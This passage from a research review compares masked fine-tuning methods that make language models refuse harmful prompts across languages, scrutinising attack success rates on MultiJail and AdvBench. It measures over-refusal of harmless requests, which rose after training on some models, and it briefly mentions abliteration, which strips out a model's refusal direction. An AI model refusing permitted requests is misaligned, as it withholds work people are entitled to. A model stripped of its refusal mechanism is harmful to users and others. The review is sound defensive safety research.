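A further control in *Who Bridges Safety?* supports the focus on connections. The researchers disabled safety neurons that were equally important but did not belong to any pathway. In Qwen, this raised attack success by 9.3% on translated AdvBench prompts and hardly at all on MultiJail, compared with 61.1% and 36.4% for the pathway neurons. (The paper apparently means percentage points.)

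### Training with a mask

After finding the components, both methods use ordinary supervised fine-tuning on refusals but let only the chosen weights change:

$$\theta_{new} = \theta - \eta\,(m \odot \nabla L)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $\eta$ is the size of the update, and $\nabla L$ measures how the loss changes with each weight. The mask $m$ is 1 for every weight that may change and 0 for every other weight, and $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication.

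The mask covers all the English safety components, including those that other languages do not yet share. The researchers hope training on translated examples will make prompts in the other languages activate more of the English components. Zhang and colleagues report that the number of shared neurons increased after training. Their method changes 0.51% to 0.57% of the weights, and the pathway method changes 0.46% to 0.71%.

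Both methods change fewer weights than MPO, which should limit damage to the model's other abilities. They don't need fewer target-language examples, though. Zhang and colleagues translated all 802 English prompts and refusals into each target language, and the pathway method also trains on translated prompts and refusals.

### The comparison on MultiJail

*Who Bridges Safety?* compares these methods on Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows attack success rates averaged over English, Chinese, Korean, Bengali and Swahili.

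| Method | Gemma, MultiJail | Gemma, AdvBench | Llama, MultiJail | Llama, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 12.32% | 3.80% | 34.92% | 24.39% |
| DPO | 11.49% | 2.89% | 17.08% | 6.91% |
| MPO | 7.36% | 2.19% | 6.22% | 3.11% |
| Shared neurons | 3.30% | 1.00% | 5.27% | 1.81% |
| Shared pathways | 2.29% | 0.19% | 4.58% | 1.00% |

The ranking is the same in every column, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of choosing the right weights. The untreated, DPO and MPO figures match those in the MPO paper for every language, so the researchers probably copied them. DPO and MPO had 100 training pairs per language, while the shared-neuron method had 802 refusals per language, which could explain part of its lead.

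The starting rates may also be too high for a fair comparison. In another test in the same paper, untreated Gemma gave harmful answers to 13.02% of the Bengali MultiJail prompts and 10.16% of the Korean ones. The rates in the main comparison were 20.32% and 14.61%. If the second measurement was more lenient, it accounts for some of the apparent improvement over MPO.

The last two rows are too close to rank. On Gemma, the one-point difference on MultiJail is about 16 of 1,575 answers, and the judges disagree on more than that. GPT-4o, the judge, agreed with a second judge model on 97% of English answers but only 65% of Swahili ones. On Llama, the order depends on the shared-neuron method's rate in Bengali, which *Who Bridges Safety?* gives as 10.03% and Zhang and colleagues report as 6.03%. With the lower rate, the shared neurons would average 4.47%, slightly better than the pathways.

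A fairer test is to train different parts of the same model on the same data. The table shows this comparison for the pathway method, with attack success rates on MultiJail over a larger set of languages. LoRA, a common method, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

| What was trained | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.93% | 31.91% | 28.11% |
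| Random pathways | 9.61% | 8.96% | 26.94% |
| All weights | 8.70% | 8.89% | 24.48% |
| LoRA | 2.54% | 5.94% | 24.90% |
| Safety pathways | 2.54% | 4.97% | 8.29% |

LoRA did exactly as well as the pathway method on Gemma and was one point behind on Llama. Even training random pathways removed nearly three quarters of Llama's harmful answers, so for that model the translated refusals matter more than which weights are trained. The pathway method had a large advantage only on Qwen.

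That advantage may depend on how well the researchers trained the alternatives. When Zhang and colleagues trained all the weights of Qwen3-8B on translated refusals, the model's rate on MultiJail fell from 19.86% to 9.25%, close to the 8.75% they got by training only the safety neurons. The two papers used different learning rates and numbers of passes through the data to train all the weights. Zhang and colleagues' LoRA results are also doubtful, because the paper reports the same rates for Gemma and Llama on both benchmarks (33.06% and 2.66%), which suggests a copying error.

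### Over-refusal and general ability

As in RefusEU, all the safety examples in these training sets pair harmful requests with refusals, so training on them risks over-refusal. *Who Bridges Safety?* measures this on XSTest, a set of harmless English questions that look dangerous. After pathway training, the refusal rate fell from 0.80% to 0.40% on Gemma and from 6.40% to 4.00% on Llama, but rose from 1.60% to 5.60% on Qwen3-8B. The paper describes these rates as comparable to those of the untreated models, although the rate more than tripled on Qwen, where the method had its clearest advantage.

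XSTest provides little evidence about over-refusal in Bengali or Swahili. The only multilingual check used exam questions, which rarely resemble harmful requests, and the trained models refused at most 0.56% of them. Zhang and colleagues give only examples, such as a model that provided a recipe for a "chocolate bomb" dessert instead of refusing. Shi and colleagues, who trained shared neurons in models that also accept images, counted refusals of 218 harmless requests. Gemma-3 refused 4 before training and 20 after, while Qwen3-VL refused 15 before and 14 after.

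General ability changed little. After pathway training, Llama's score on a multilingual exam fell from 51.85% to 51.40%, and Qwen's rose from 58.85% to 59.25%. MPO also changed exam scores by less than a point. Zhang and colleagues compare their method with full training, which reduced Gemma's exam score from 79.04% to 12.88%. That is below the 25% expected from guessing, so the run probably broke the model and is a poor baseline.

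### Training on English data alone

A method that used the overlap between languages might need no translated examples. Both studies tested this by training the English safety components only on English refusals. The table shows attack success rates on MultiJail.

| Components | Model | Untreated | English data only | English and translated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety neurons | Gemma-2-9B | 10.93% | 23.49% | 1.59% |
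| Safety neurons | Llama-3.1-8B | 31.47% | 10.98% | 2.22% |
| Safety neurons | Qwen3-8B | 19.86% | 21.72% | 8.75% |
| Safety pathways | Gemma-2-9B | 12.32% | 3.87% | 2.29% |
| Safety pathways | Qwen3-8B | 15.17% | 23.39% | 8.29% |

Training on English data alone cut harmful answers by about two thirds in Llama. In Gemma, it cut them by a similar share in one study and doubled their rate in the other. In Qwen, it reduced harmful answers to translated AdvBench prompts in both studies but did not reduce them on MultiJail in either.

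It is unclear whether training on English data made Qwen worse. Qwen's MultiJail rate before training is 15.17% in the pathway experiment but 28.11% in the paper's comparison of training methods, which averages over two more languages. The paper may have swapped Qwen's starting rates for MultiJail and AdvBench in the pathway experiment, since the AdvBench rate there is 22.79% and Qwen does better on AdvBench than on MultiJail elsewhere. If so, English-only training barely changed the MultiJail rate (22.79% before and 23.39% after).

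*Who Bridges Safety?* also derives a condition for when English data should help. Suppose the training loss is $L_{en} + \alpha L_t$, the loss on English refusals plus a weight $\alpha$ times the loss on refusals in the target language. For a small update of size $\eta$, the change in the target-language loss is approximately

$$\Delta L_t \approx -\eta\left(\nabla L_t \cdot \nabla L_{en} + \alpha\,\|\nabla L_t\|^2\right)$$

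where the gradients cover only the shared weights. The derivation assumes that weights outside a language's own safety pathways hardly affect its loss. The first term is positive if the two languages would change the shared weights in similar ways. The second term comes from the target-language data and can never be negative.

With English data alone, $\alpha$ is zero and only the first term remains. If the English gradient is $(1, 0)$ and the target gradient is $(0.5, 1)$, their product is 0.5, so English training reduces the target-language loss. If the target gradient is $(-0.1, 1)$, the product is −0.1 and English training increases the loss slightly. Adding translated data with $\alpha = 1$ contributes 1.01, which outweighs the −0.1. Sharing weights is therefore not enough for transfer from English data alone, because the English and target gradients on those weights must also have a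 positive product.

The researchers checked this agreement indirectly. For each language, they measured how much each neuron's activation differed between harmful and ordinary prompts, then compared the resulting vector with the English one. On the shared pathways, the cosine similarities were positive for every language in all three models, and higher than on random pathways. They were generally lower for languages with less pretraining data, such as Nepali. But English data did not help Qwen on MultiJail despite its positive similarities, so agreement between activations does not guarantee agreement between gradients.

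Shi and colleagues had more success with English data. They found neurons that respond to harm in both images and text, kept those that English shares with at least one of five other languages, and trained only these, about 0.03% of the weights, on English examples. In Arabic, Norwegian, Finnish and Russian, which they had not used to find or train the neurons, the attack success rate on text-based harms fell from 33.0% to 5.5% in Gemma-3, from 18.6% to 3.0% in Llama-3.2 and from 21.3% to 8.5% in Qwen3-VL. Training all the weights on the same English data also helped in all three models, but less.

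The results are weakest for low-resource languages. On the Javanese prompts of MultiJail, Qwen3-VL's rate fell only from 5.71% to 4.76%, a drop of three prompts out of 315. Full training on English data raised it to 8.57%. The Bengali rate fell to zero, but it was only 0.32%, or one prompt, before training.

These results suggest that English refusals transfer reliably only in some models and mostly to languages with plenty of data. This agrees with Krasnodębska and colleagues' finding that English-only DPO is not enough for safety across languages.

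Training on translated data in some languages seems to make a model safer in others. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, training Gemma on refusals in every language except the one tested lowered its average rate on MultiJail from 10.10% to 3.87% across five held-out languages. The improvement was smallest in Afrikaans, which started from a low rate, and in Bengali, where the rate fell from 13.02% to 7.30%. Zhang and colleagues ran the same test on Llama, whose Bengali rate fell from 66% to 13% on one benchmark and from 73% to 15% on the other. A developer without Bengali data could therefore make the model much safer in Bengali by training on other languages. Neither study held out a language with as little data as Yoruba or Bashkir.

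### Training on the refusal direction

None of these methods trains on the refusal direction. MPO works on the probabilities of whole answers, the consistency loss on whole representations, and the masked methods on the weights of selected neurons. *Who Bridges Safety?* computes vectors for the difference between harmful and ordinary prompts and compares them across languages, but only to check its theory. Abliteration uses the refusal direction to change the weights, but it removes the direction's effect instead of strengthening it.

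A training objective could combine MPO's idea with the direction. For each harmful prompt, it would penalise the model when the translated version extends less far along the refusal direction than the English version:

$$L = \left(h^{t} \cdot v - h^{en}_{ref} \cdot v\right)^2$$

Here $h^t$ is the activation for the translated prompt, $h^{en}_{ref}$ is the activation for the English prompt in a frozen copy of the model, and $v$ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1. Applying the same term to harmless prompts would keep their activations at their English positions, which could avoid the over-refusal that clamping causes. The objective would need translated prompts but no translated answers.

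This method might not work everywhere, for two reasons. Ivanova found that the signals for Bashkir and Tajik align with the English one at different layers, so a loss at a single layer might train the wrong activations. A model could also learn to match the English value at that layer without refusing, since later layers might process English and the other language differently. Researchers could test for both problems by training on high-resource languages and then measuring refusals of harmful and harmless prompts in Tajik, where steering only partly worked.
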